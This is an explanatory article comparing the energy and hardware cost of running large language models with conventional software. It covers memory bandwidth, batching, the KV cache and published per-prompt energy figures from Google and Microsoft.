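# The energy and hardware cost of running large language models compared with conventional software, and what it means for where they can be used

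## What happens inside a computer when it runs a language model instead of an ordinary program?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Like all software, an LLM runs on a chip as a long series of simple steps, each of which uses electricity. An LLM needs far more steps than most software, and the number depends less on what the user asked. A spelling checker looks a word up in a list, while an LLM correcting the same word performs billions of multiplications and additions for every few letters it produces.

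Inference means running a finished model, and training is the earlier process that produced it. Data centres mostly run inference on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs.

### Tokens, weights and the two phases of a run

An LLM handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is about four to five letters of English, at one byte per letter. Software splits the input into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The computer then passes each list through a series of layers. In each layer, it multiplies the list by large tables of stored numbers, adds up the products and sends the result to the next layer. Part of each layer, called attention, also relates the current token to every earlier one. After the last layer, the computer produces a score for every token in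 the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process to choose the next one.

The stored numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed during inference. An "8B" model has 8 billion weights, which fill 16 gigabytes of memory in a common format that uses two bytes per weight.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases of a run, prefill and decode, with very different characteristics. In prefill, the chip processes all the input tokens at once. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. The KV cache carries intermediate results from prefill into decode, so the chip doesn't have to recompute the earlier text at every step. The cache grows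 in proportion to the combined length of the input and output. Memory speed usually limits how fast decode can run, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each new token. Operators reduce this bottleneck by serving many requests in one pass.

### Two operations per weight

To multiply a list by a table, the computer multiplies each weight in the table by one number from the list and adds the product to a running total. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights, so it requires a million multiplications and a million additions. *SweetSpot* (2026), a model for predicting the energy efficiency of inference, counts each multiplication-and-addition pair as two operations, which is the standard convention. *AgentTTS* (2025), a paper on dividing a computing budget among the steps of a complex task, derives the same figure for a whole model, about two operations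 per weight per token. This figure leaves out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, because the computer looks up a single row there instead of multiplying.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, compared with about two for inference. The extra four come from a backward pass that works out how to adjust the weights (*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model). *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses the training figure in a formula for inference, which triples its estimate of the arithmetic.

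Attention adds work that depends on the length of the text, not on the weights. *AgentTTS* gives a formula in which each earlier token adds four operations times the number of layers times the width of the model (the length of the list of numbers for one token). For an example model in *How To Scale Your Model*, with 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 16 billion weights, each earlier token adds roughly a million operations, compared with 32 billion for the weights. After 1,000 tokens of text, attention adds about 3 percent. It matches the work for the weights only at around 30,000 tokens, so the rule of two holds well for short and medium texts.

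An 8-billion-weight model therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, or 8 trillion for a 500-token answer. The same rule applies to input tokens.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A model is dense if every weight takes part in the calculation for every token. Such a model does as much arithmetic to produce "France" after "Paris is the capital of" as it does to produce a digit in the answer to a hard sum. The usual way to put more computation into a hard question is to generate more tokens. Reasoning models do this by producing a long sequence of "thought" tokens before the answer.

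Mixture-of-experts models reduce the computation needed per token. They split a layer's large block of weights into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small routing step sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 experts. The names of these models often give both the total number of weights and the number used for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion of them for each token. At about two operations per active weight, it needs about 44 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 470 billion. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B uses about 4 billion weights per token, so it needs about half as many operations as a dense 8B model, though it has more than three times as many weights.

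The design is now common. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models released between July 2024 and August 2026, and half of them were mixtures of experts. The design reduces arithmetic, but the machine still has to hold all 235 billion weights in memory because the next token may go to different experts. In the standard design, each token goes to a fixed number of experts, so an easy token takes as much computation as a hard one.

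### The same count for a conventional program

Conventional software follows written rules. Its instructions branch, running some steps only if a condition holds, so the input determines how much work the computer does. Sorting is a convenient example because programmers have counted its steps exactly. The basic step is comparing two items to see which goes first.

The design notes for the sorting routine in the programming language Python list how many comparisons it made to sort 1,048,576 items. Items in random order took 19.6 million comparisons, which is within 1 percent of the mathematical minimum for any method that sorts by comparing. Items already in order took 1.05 million. The routine looks for stretches that are in order and merges them, and here one stretch covered the whole list, so a single pass was enough. An ordered list with 1 percent of its items replaced at random took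 1.69 million.

Generating one token with a dense 8B model takes 16 billion operations, about as many as sorting a million randomly ordered numbers 800 times. If the numbers are already sorted, the equivalent is about 15,000 sorts, because each sort takes fewer operations while the token still takes 16 billion.

### From operations to energy

Battery life and electricity bills depend on energy use, and the number of operations is only a rough guide to it. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, and one watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has a rated power of about 700 watts, so at that level it uses 700 joules every second, or 700 Wh in an hour. A chip that draws more power can still use less energy per token. If the H100 produced 7,000 tokens a second at 700 watts, each token would take 0.1 joules,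 while a 30-watt laptop chip producing 10 tokens a second would use 3 joules per token.

Counting steps predicts energy use well for one kind of program on one machine. In *Energy and Time Complexity for Sorting Algorithms in Java*, Carter, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran four sorting methods on a laptop with lists of 25,000 to a million items and took 12,960 measurements. The theoretical step count explained more than 99 percent of the variation in energy for three of the methods and more than 94 percent for the fourth.

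The link between operations and energy is looser with language models. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a study of models for programming tasks, found no correlation between the two when the models looked for duplicated code, but a positive correlation when they predicted security flaws. It recommends running time as a better guide. Running time can also mislead. In *TokenJoule* (2026), Karfakis, Yao and colleagues measured runs on Nvidia's older A100 GPU that took within 10 percent of the same time but differed in energy use by a factor of up to 6.6.

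Their explanation is that energy depends on the total of all the work in the chip, and each kind of work has its own price. They write it as

E = Σ Nᵢeᵢ + P × T

where Nᵢ is the amount of one kind of activity, eᵢ is the energy it takes per unit, P is the power the chip draws even when idle, and T is the running time. On the A100, an operation in the units that multiply tables takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operation in the general arithmetic units takes 12.97. Reading one byte from the memory beside the chip takes 104.88.

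Fetching a two-byte weight takes about 210 picojoules and using it in arithmetic takes 1.4, a ratio of 150 to 1. For the 8B model, the 16 billion operations per token take about 0.011 joules, and reading all the weights once takes about 1.7 joules. If many requests share that reading, the energy per token falls steeply, although each token needs the same arithmetic.

When an ordinary processor adds two numbers, nearly all the energy goes to fetching, decoding and scheduling the instruction. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020), adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.063 picojoules, but a general-purpose processor uses over 250 picojoules to carry out the add instruction, about 4,000 times as much. An accelerator spreads that overhead over a whole block of multiplications, so a single step in a sorting program can use several hundred times as much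 energy as a single operation in an LLM.

Measurements of sorting support this. For *Experience and Guidelines for Sorting Algorithm Choices and Their Energy Efficiency* (2022), Meissner, Kamthania and colleagues measured the energy use of whole servers at the power supply. On one server, a good merge sort used about 1.3 joules per million integers, and quicksort used about 5.6. (These figures assume the results are in bytes per joule, as in the paper's formula. The unit in the results table is kilobytes per joule, but that would mean a server ran on about half a watt.) A 2023 entry in the energy category of Sort Benchmark, a public contest, sorted 190,000 records per joule on a laptop processor, or about 5 joules per million records.

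Vartziotis and colleagues cite a measurement of 0.00927 Wh for an 8B model to process 500 input tokens and produce 500 output tokens. That is 33 joules, or 0.07 joules per output token, which is possible only if many requests share each reading of the weights. By these figures, one merge sort uses roughly 20 times as much energy as one token, even though the token takes 800 times as many operations. The factor of 20 is rough because the sorting figure includes the whole server and comes from much longer lists. Without sharing, reading the weights would take 1.7 joules per token, slightly more than the merge sort, so in neither case can the ratio of operations be used to estimate the ratio of energy.

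### Per token, per byte and per task

Comparing a token with a sort also means comparing part of an answer with a finished job. The 500-token answer uses as much energy as about 25 of the merge sorts. How a language model's energy use compares with that of other software depends a good deal on the unit of comparison, and three units are in use.

Energy per token is the usual unit for comparing models and chips. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* defines it as the electrical energy consumed per token produced, and gives two ways to calculate it, whose results are not interchangeable. One divides the power budget of the whole facility, including cooling, by the rate of token output. The other uses readings from the accelerators alone. Yang and Armour point out that a model's energy per token also varies with the hardware, the serving software and the length of the text. In their tests, ranking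 models by the number of tokens they generated put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order for energy, and two models with almost identical token counts differed in energy use by a factor of 23. Energy per token can't be used to compare language models with conventional programs, because conventional programs don't produce tokens.

Language models and conventional software can be compared by the energy they use per byte of text. A compression program and a language model can both process the same file, and the model's energy per token can be converted to energy per byte by dividing by the four to five bytes in each token. The comparison works best for compression, where both do the same job and anyone can check that the original text comes back intact. It is of little use for tasks such as answering a question, where the number of bytes is a poor measure of what the user gets.

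Energy per task counts everything that goes into a result, including thought tokens and failed attempts, and is the unit closest to what a user pays for. Yang and Armour found that models scoring above 80 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, used 1.5 to 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. Comparing language models with conventional software this way requires a task that both can do to a similar standard, but for much of what people ask of language models, such as drafting a letter from a few notes, no conventional program exists.

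## Why does memory bandwidth limit how fast and how cheaply a model can answer?

An accelerator stores a model's weights in memory chips beside the processor and has to copy them onto the processor before it can use them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can copy per second. Fetching a weight takes far more energy and time than the arithmetic on it. When a model writes an answer for a single user, the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time because the next weights have not arrived.

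### One token per pass

The processor has a small, fast store called a cache, but on an H100 it holds only about 50 megabytes (Erdil, 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*). The weights of the 8B model take up 16 gigabytes, so in decode the chip has to read all of them from memory again for each token.

Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, the chip takes 4.8 milliseconds to read 16 gigabytes of weights. It has to read them for each token, so one user gets at most about 209 tokens a second.

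The arithmetic takes almost no time by comparison. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) gives the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for ordinary tables of weights. (Nvidia's specification lists a rate twice as high, which applies only to tables in which half the weights are zero.) The 16 billion operations for one token therefore take 0.016 milliseconds, about a third of one percent of the reading time.

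Actual speeds are lower than 209 tokens a second. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains about 75 percent of its rated bandwidth, which would give 157. *Inference Arithmetic*, a guide to such calculations, cites benchmarks in which real systems running a 70B model reached 20 to 50 percent of their theoretical peak output.

In prefill, the chip can read a block of weights once and apply it to every input token. With 1,000 input tokens, reading the weights still takes 4.8 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes 16, so arithmetic limits the speed. Prefill multiplies one table of numbers by another, while decode for one user multiplies a table by a single list. *How to Scale Your Model* explains that multiplying two tables takes more operations per byte than almost any other calculation. Accelerators are built around that kind of multiplication, so decode for one user leaves most of their arithmetic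 hardware unused.

This difference affects prices. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimates that decode at practical speeds uses about 17 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity and prefill probably 50 percent or more. On that basis, an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token. Erdil found roughly the same ratio in OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

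*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines two ratios that engineers use to describe this balance. The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it performs divided by the number of bytes it reads from memory. The machine balance of a chip is its peak number of operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a calculation when its arithmetic intensity is below the machine balance, and the chip's peak arithmetic rate limits it when the intensity is above.

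The roofline model combines them into an upper bound, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, write as

operations per second ≤ min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the arithmetic intensity. On a graph, the bound rises with intensity and then goes flat at P, like the outline of a roof.

Decoding for one user takes two operations for each two-byte weight, so its intensity is 1 operation per byte. The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, which gives it a balance of about 295 operations per byte. At an intensity of 1, memory bandwidth limits the chip to 3.35 trillion operations per second, and 99.7 percent of its arithmetic speed goes unused.

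*Pipeline-Native Transformers* gives the example of an ordinary processor that performs a trillion operations per second and reads 50 gigabytes per second, a balance of 20 operations per byte. It could read the 8B model's weights about three times a second. The H100 is nearly 1,000 times as fast at arithmetic but has only 67 times the bandwidth, so a single user would get tokens 67 times as fast.

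Prefill's intensity grows with the length of the input up to a point. For a 70B Llama model, *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* shows it starting to fall beyond about 10,000 input tokens. *FengHuang* (2025), which proposes a new memory system, calculates that Qwen3 reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. It adds that mixtures of experts and other sparse designs are making some prefill work memory-bound too, because each weight serves fewer of the input tokens.

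### Sharing each reading among many requests

A chip can serve many users each time it reads the weights. It fetches a block of weights, applies it to the current token of every user's answer, and moves on to the next block. The number of requests it handles together is the batch size. With a batch of 50, the chip still reads the 8B model's 16 gigabytes of weights once per pass, but each pass produces 50 tokens. Current serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones between passes, so a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one.

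Erdil's formula for the time per pass, leaving aside the KV cache, is

time = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

where p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of weights, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the arithmetic speed. The first term is the reading time, which stays the same however many users share it. The second is the arithmetic time, which grows with every request. They are equal when

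b = p × C / (2 × B)

For 16-bit weights on an H100, this gives a batch of 295 requests. Adding a request doesn't slow the others down until the batch reaches that size, after which each new one does and total output stops growing. The number of weights cancels out, so the threshold doesn't depend on the model's size. *How fast can an LLM go?* also gets 295 with 8-bit weights, because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast and has half as many bytes to read.

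Mixtures of experts need much larger batches than dense models. Suppose each token uses one in 32 of a model's experts. A single request then reads one thirty-second of the expert weights per token. But 32 requests will mostly choose different experts, and by Erdil's formula the chip then reads about 64 percent of the expert weights in each pass. Batching the 32 requests therefore cuts the reading per token by only about a third, compared with 97 percent for a dense model. Keeping the arithmetic units fully busy on the expert weights would take a batch of roughly 9,400 requests.

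A model can also use one read of its weights to process several tokens of the same answer. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process input in prefill, so each correct guess saves a pass. If the large model accepts 80 percent of the guesses, Erdil calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, could go from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token.

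### What the KV cache does to large batches

Every request has its own KV cache, and the chip has to read that cache again for each new token. Batching spreads the cost of the weights, but a cache is of use only to the request it belongs to. Its size in bytes, at 16 bits per number, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × tokens × 2

The first 2 is there because the cache holds two lists, called keys and values, for every token. The heads are parallel parts of the attention step, and the final 2 is the size of each number in bytes. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 8B needs 537 megabytes of cache for about 4,000 tokens of text. For 128,000 tokens it needs 17.2 gigabytes, which is more than the weights take up.

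The table shows this calculation for Llama 3 8B on one H100. It assumes that the chip reaches its full rated bandwidth and rents for $2 an hour, the price Erdil uses. The largest batch for each text length is the most that fits in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Tokens of text per request | Batch size | Gigabytes read per pass | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Rent per million tokens |
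|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 16.5 | 203 | 203 | $2.74 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 20.3 | 165 | 1,320 | $0.42 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 33.2 | 101 | 3,230 | $0.17 |
| 4,000 | 119 | 79.9 | 42 | 4,990 | $0.11 |
| 128,000 | 1 | 33.2 | 101 | 101 | $5.51 |
| 128,000 | 3 | 67.6 | 50 | 149 | $3.74 |

At 4,000 tokens per request, the memory fills at a batch of 119 requests, well short of the 295 at which arithmetic would become the limit. Beyond a batch of about 30, the chip reads more cache than weights. Increasing the batch from 32 requests to 119 raises total output by only about half and cuts each user's speed by more than half. At 128,000 tokens per request, only three requests fit, and each output token costs over 30 times as much as in a full batch of short requests.

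Hardware measurements show the same effect. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) recorded activity inside H100s running two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. As the batches and texts grew, the parts of the model that multiply by weights used the hardware more efficiently, but attention did not, because its arithmetic intensity stayed almost constant. Eventually, reading cached data for attention used up the available memory bandwidth, and total output levelled off while response times kept rising. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that attention's intensity was between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte at both small and large batch sizes.

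Model designers can raise that figure by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 2 7B doesn't do this and needs 2.1 gigabytes of cache for 4,000 tokens, four times as much as Llama 3 8B. If g heads share a set, the intensity of attention is about g operations per byte at 16 bits. Erdil puts g at 4 to 12 in the leading open models with conventional attention, which is so far below 295 that decode over long texts is memory-bound at any batch size. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache further, to about 60 kilobytes per token, but this requires more arithmetic. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, needs about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, it has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every new token, which alone costs about $6 per million tokens at the same $2 an hour.

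### Response times

Operators often stop adding requests before the memory is full, because users would have to wait too long. In the table, an operator that promises each user 100 tokens per second can run at most 32 short requests at once, and pays about 50 percent more per token than with a full batch. Speed matters most for reasoning models, where 10,000 thought tokens take about 100 seconds at 101 tokens per second and about four minutes at 42.

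The target speed depends on the job. *FLINT* (2026), a design for adding flash memory to accelerators, plans for at most 50 milliseconds per output token, or at least 20 tokens a second. The wait for the first token, which depends mainly on prefill, usually has a separate target. Modular's *llm inference metrics*, a software vendor's guide, suggests under 500 milliseconds for a chatbot and under 100 for code completion, while a long report that someone reads once a day can take 30 seconds. In 100 milliseconds, an H100 running an 8B model could process about 6,000 input tokens at full arithmetic speed, or 3,000 at half speed, leaving out attention.

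Generating text slightly more slowly for each user can save a lot of energy. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled Llama 3 70B on 128 accelerators with 4,000 tokens of text per user. Reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second allowed a batch large enough to produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Their estimates leave out software overhead, so the absolute speeds are optimistic. The trade-off is also much less favourable for larger dense models and longer texts.

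Batching also requires enough users. A company running its own model for a few employees may have only one or two requests at any moment, and a laptop usually has one. However efficient the chip is, each reading of the weights then serves only one or two requests.

### The energy cost of a reading

Data-centre accelerators use High Bandwidth Memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, one stack of the latest generation, HBM4, draws approximately 40 watts and delivers approximately 1,638 gigabytes per second. Dividing the power by the bandwidth gives about 24 picojoules per byte. When the 8B model serves a single user, reading the 16 gigabytes needed for each token therefore takes about 0.4 joules.

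Other estimates are higher. The A100 measurements by Karfakis and colleagues imply 1.7 joules for the same read, and the H100 figure used by Vartziotis and colleagues, 11.68 picojoules per bit, implies 1.5 joules. Both chips have older memory, and the measurements may include the energy used to move data across the processor as well as within the memory stack. It seems reasonable to use 0.4 joules as a low estimate for new hardware and 1.5 to 1.7 joules for older chips.

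At HBM4's 24 picojoules per byte, batching 32 short requests reduces the memory energy to about 0.025 joules per token. Three requests with 128,000 tokens each, however, need about 0.55 joules per token, more than one short request processed alone. Ordinary DDR5 memory, which most servers use, takes about 235 picojoules per byte by Ma and Patterson's figures, roughly ten times as much as HBM4.

In *Towards Green AI*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) measured how text length affects the energy use of small models. They ran ten models of 3 to 7 billion weights on programming tasks, with inputs of about 50 to 8,000 tokens, and read the GPU's energy use every tenth of a second. The energy per token rose as the answers grew longer. Larger inputs also raised the energy per output token, by 1.3 to 51.8 percent depending on the model. Differences in cache size could account for much of that range. At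 8,000 tokens, the cache adds about 7 percent to the bytes that Llama 3 8B reads per token, and about 31 percent for Llama 2 7B. Each trial ran only once, so the exact percentages may be imprecise.

### The memory wall

Memory bandwidth has long grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, a trend known as the memory wall. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing.

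The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth also exists for 16-bit numbers, which language models use instead of 64-bit ones. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second and 2,039 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, or 153 operations per byte. Its successor, the H100, is 3.2 times as fast at arithmetic but has only 1.6 times the bandwidth, which raises the ratio to 295. An operator who moved from the A100 to the H100 needed nearly twice the batch size to make full use of the new chip.

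Memory capacity is also growing more slowly, and it determines how many caches fit beside the weights. HBM is made of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. The capacity of a single DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years. Ma and Patterson point out that the next quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years.

They trace the problem to the history of the hardware, since accelerators for inference have mostly been scaled-down versions of training systems. Training resembles prefill in that it handles many tokens at once. At the start of 2026, they knew of no GPU or TPU designed solely for running LLMs. Faster arithmetic does little to speed up decode, so they recommend work on memory and on the links between chips, including stacked flash memory and processors placed closer to the memory.

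### Models spread over many chips

Many models don't fit on one chip. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, serving 32 users with 64,000 tokens of text each, needs at least 881 gigabytes of memory, including 504 gigabytes of KV cache. That would fill about a dozen H100s. Splitting a model across chips also increases the available bandwidth, since each chip reads only its own share of the weights.

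The chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, and none can continue until the exchange is complete. For a single user, each exchange in a 70B model carries about 16 kilobytes, which an H100's links could transfer in 0.04 microseconds. But setting up the exchange and passing the data from chip to chip takes several microseconds, so latency, the delay before data arrives, matters more here than the bandwidth of the links.

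Erdil calculates how much splitting a model across chips can speed it up. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each requiring four exchanges between chips, or 320 exchanges per token. On 26 H100s, a simple version of the calculation gives about 8 microseconds per exchange, or 2.6 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights takes another 1.6 milliseconds, so the model generates about 234 tokens per second, the maximum for any number of chips. With 104 chips, reading the weights would take only 0.4 milliseconds, but the exchanges would take 5.9, and the speed would fall to about 160 tokens per second.

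For large models and short texts, Erdil concludes that latency between chips limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. Doubling memory bandwidth would shorten the time per token by only about 20 percent. Ma and Patterson also rank latency above bandwidth for the links between chips, but they treat memory as an equally serious problem. These views are compatible because Erdil's result concerns the highest speed an operator can reach by adding chips, while the cost of each token still depends heavily on how many users share each read from memory. For long texts, Erdil also finds that memory bandwidth is the main constraint.

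Faster links between chips would make answers much faster. Davies and colleagues assume that large groups of chips can exchange data in 1.5 microseconds, and get 776 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B on 128 accelerators. Erdil's more detailed calculation, based on timings from Nvidia's communication software, assumes roughly 20 microseconds for an exchange among 48 chips and gets at most 122 tokens per second, even with speculative decoding. Much of the difference comes from the links, although the assumed chips also differ. Mixture-of-experts models add another delay. *FLINT* attributes most of their waiting time to uneven routing, where some chips receive more tokens than others and the chips with fewer tokens wait for the rest to finish.

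### Why most conventional programs avoid the problem

Conventional programs often work on data small enough to fit in a processor's cache. A million four-byte integers take up 4 megabytes, so many processors can sort them with few trips to main memory. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older generation of chips in which reading 64 bits from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, hundreds of times as much as reading from a cache. A program that reuses the same few megabytes spends that energy once to load them, then reads them from the cache. A language model reads all its weights before it reuses the first one, and by then later weights have replaced it in the cache.

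Programs that search large amounts of data can usually skip most of it. To find one record among a billion in sorted order, a program checks the middle record, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. This takes about 30 steps. If each step reads 64 bytes, the usual minimum for DDR5 memory, the search reads about 2 kilobytes. A dense 8B model reads 8 million times as much to generate one token when it serves one request at a time.

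Some conventional jobs are as memory-bound as decode. Adding up a column of numbers in a large database takes about one operation per number, so its arithmetic intensity is even lower than a language model's when serving one user. But the program reads each number only once, while the 8B model reads its 16 gigabytes of weights again for every token it writes for that user. A 500-token answer therefore requires reading 8 terabytes.

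## How much energy does a token or an answer take when it is measured?

A short chat answer from a large commercial service takes a few tenths of a watt-hour, and a long reasoning answer takes roughly ten times as much or more. Some of the evidence comes from power meters and sensors, and the rest consists of estimates based on a server's power and how fast it produces tokens. Published figures for the same model can differ by a factor of more than ten because they cover different equipment and some machines were much busier than others.

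### Which equipment a figure counts

The measurement boundary is the equipment whose energy a figure includes. The narrowest boundary in common use is the accelerator alone, which has a power sensor that software can read. A wider one covers the whole server, including its ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and fans. The widest also includes idle spare machines, cooling and losses from converting electricity. Operators express cooling and conversion losses as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole site divided by the energy that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.1 means the site uses 10 percent more energy than its computers do.

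In May 2025, Google measured the energy used by text prompts to Gemini Apps, its chat assistant, and it has published figures under several measurement boundaries (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). The table adds up the figures for the median prompt.

| Equipment counted | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
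| Accelerators, across all data centres | 0.14 |
| The same, plus CPUs and their memory | 0.20 |
| The same, plus idle machines | 0.22 |
| The same, plus cooling and power conversion | 0.24 |

The last figure is 2.4 times the first. About 0.04 Wh of the gap comes from the choice of data centres, and 0.10 Wh comes from equipment that the narrow boundary leaves out. Based on these numbers, multiplying an accelerator-only figure by 1.7 gives a rough total for the whole data centre, though other operators may need a different multiplier. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accelerators account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's energy, which implies a multiplier of 1.4 to 2.

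What a measurement includes also matters on small devices. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) describes tests on Nvidia's Jetson, a compact computer for use outside data centres. While a 12-billion-weight Gemma model processed an image, the GPU drew 29.7 watts and the CPU 8.1, so measuring only the GPU would have missed about a fifth of their combined power. The whole board used 943 joules for a 256-token run, or 3.7 joules per token.

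Two benchmarks can give different results even if both measure only the GPU's energy use. Elsworth and colleagues report that published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B range from about 0.28 to 1.7 Wh per prompt. The higher figure matches the AI Energy Score, a benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face in which the model handles one request at a time. This makes models easy to compare, but commercial services process many requests together.

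### Google's measurement of Gemini

Google's figure comes from measuring a working service. Elsworth and colleagues identified every model behind the app, including the small ones that classify prompts and route them to other models. They recorded power at the machines' power supplies, added it up over a day or longer, and divided by the number of prompts.

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the median from each model's average energy per prompt. They ranked the models from lowest to highest average, found the model that served the prompt halfway along this ranking, and reported that model's average. As an invented example, if a small model answers 60 percent of prompts at 0.24 Wh each and a large reasoning model answers the rest at 3 Wh, the median by this method is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.34 Wh. They chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of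 energy, either because they involve many tokens or because they go to little-used models. The median is a fair description of a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate Google's total.

The figure excludes the internet connection, the user's device, data storage, model training, and prompts that ask for images or video. It also excludes the network inside the data centre, which the team estimates to be negligible for text. Google doesn't give the number of tokens in the median prompt, so nobody outside the company can convert 0.24 Wh into joules per token.

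Other researchers have objected to these omissions. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, complain that company disclosures typically describe a single representative query, which hides how energy varies with length. Chung and colleagues say Google's disclosure has the most comprehensive scope of any, but add that measurements on internal systems are hard to generalise. Google also reports that its figure, from May 2025, had fallen 33-fold over the preceding year, so it may be a poor guide to the service in late 2026.

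Google's rivals have disclosed less. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what equipment that figure covers or how OpenAI calculated it. The French company Mistral published carbon emissions and water use for a typical 400-token response. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, finds the three companies' disclosures useful but hard to compare because they differ in boundaries, workloads and units. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) says the major labs refuse to fully quantify their energy use.

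### Microsoft's estimate from token throughput

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, took a different route. They estimated the energy of a query from public data on open models, with the formula

energy in Wh = PUE × P × L / (3.6 × T)

where P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the number of output tokens in the answer, and T is the number of output tokens per second that the server produces for all its users together. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours.

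A server with eight H100s has a maximum power of 11.3 kilowatts, and the team assumes that a busy one averages around 70 percent of that, or 7.9 kilowatts. In one of the benchmarks they use, such a server running Llama 3.1 405B produces 3,662 tokens per second when each request has 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which comes to 2.2 joules per token. At a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer then takes 0.22 Wh. The accuracy of this estimate is limited by that of the throughput figure. A second benchmark in their data, for the same model, number of chips and text lengths, gives only 2,050 tokens per second, which raises the energy per answer to 0.39 Wh.

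The team ran the formula 10,000 times with randomly drawn values for output length, power and PUE. Their main results are for three models with more than 200 billion weights: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra. They considered ordinary queries, with a median of 300 output tokens, and the longer queries typical of reasoning models, with a median of 5,000.

The 2025 preprint gives medians of 0.34 Wh for an ordinary query and 4.32 Wh for a long one. The version published in *Joule*, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, lowers these to 0.31 Wh and 3.91 Wh. Both fell by about 9 percent, which suggests a change in a factor that multiplies every estimate. That factor is plausibly PUE, since the published version adds references to Microsoft's and Google's own PUE figures, but this is an inference.

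As with Google, the median is well below the mean. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each. This is the figure needed for planning a power supply, and it is more than twice the median of 0.31 Wh. Part of the difference is a 31 percent allowance for uneven demand, networking and spare servers. The rest arises because a minority of answers are long or come from less efficient models, which raises the average.

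When Microsoft presented the study to customers in June 2026, it said that a typical query to some of the largest models uses between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. That is the interquartile range, so half of the simulated queries fall outside it. These estimates are among the most recent from a large AI company, but they come from the simulation, and Microsoft hasn't published a metered figure for its Copilot assistant alongside them.

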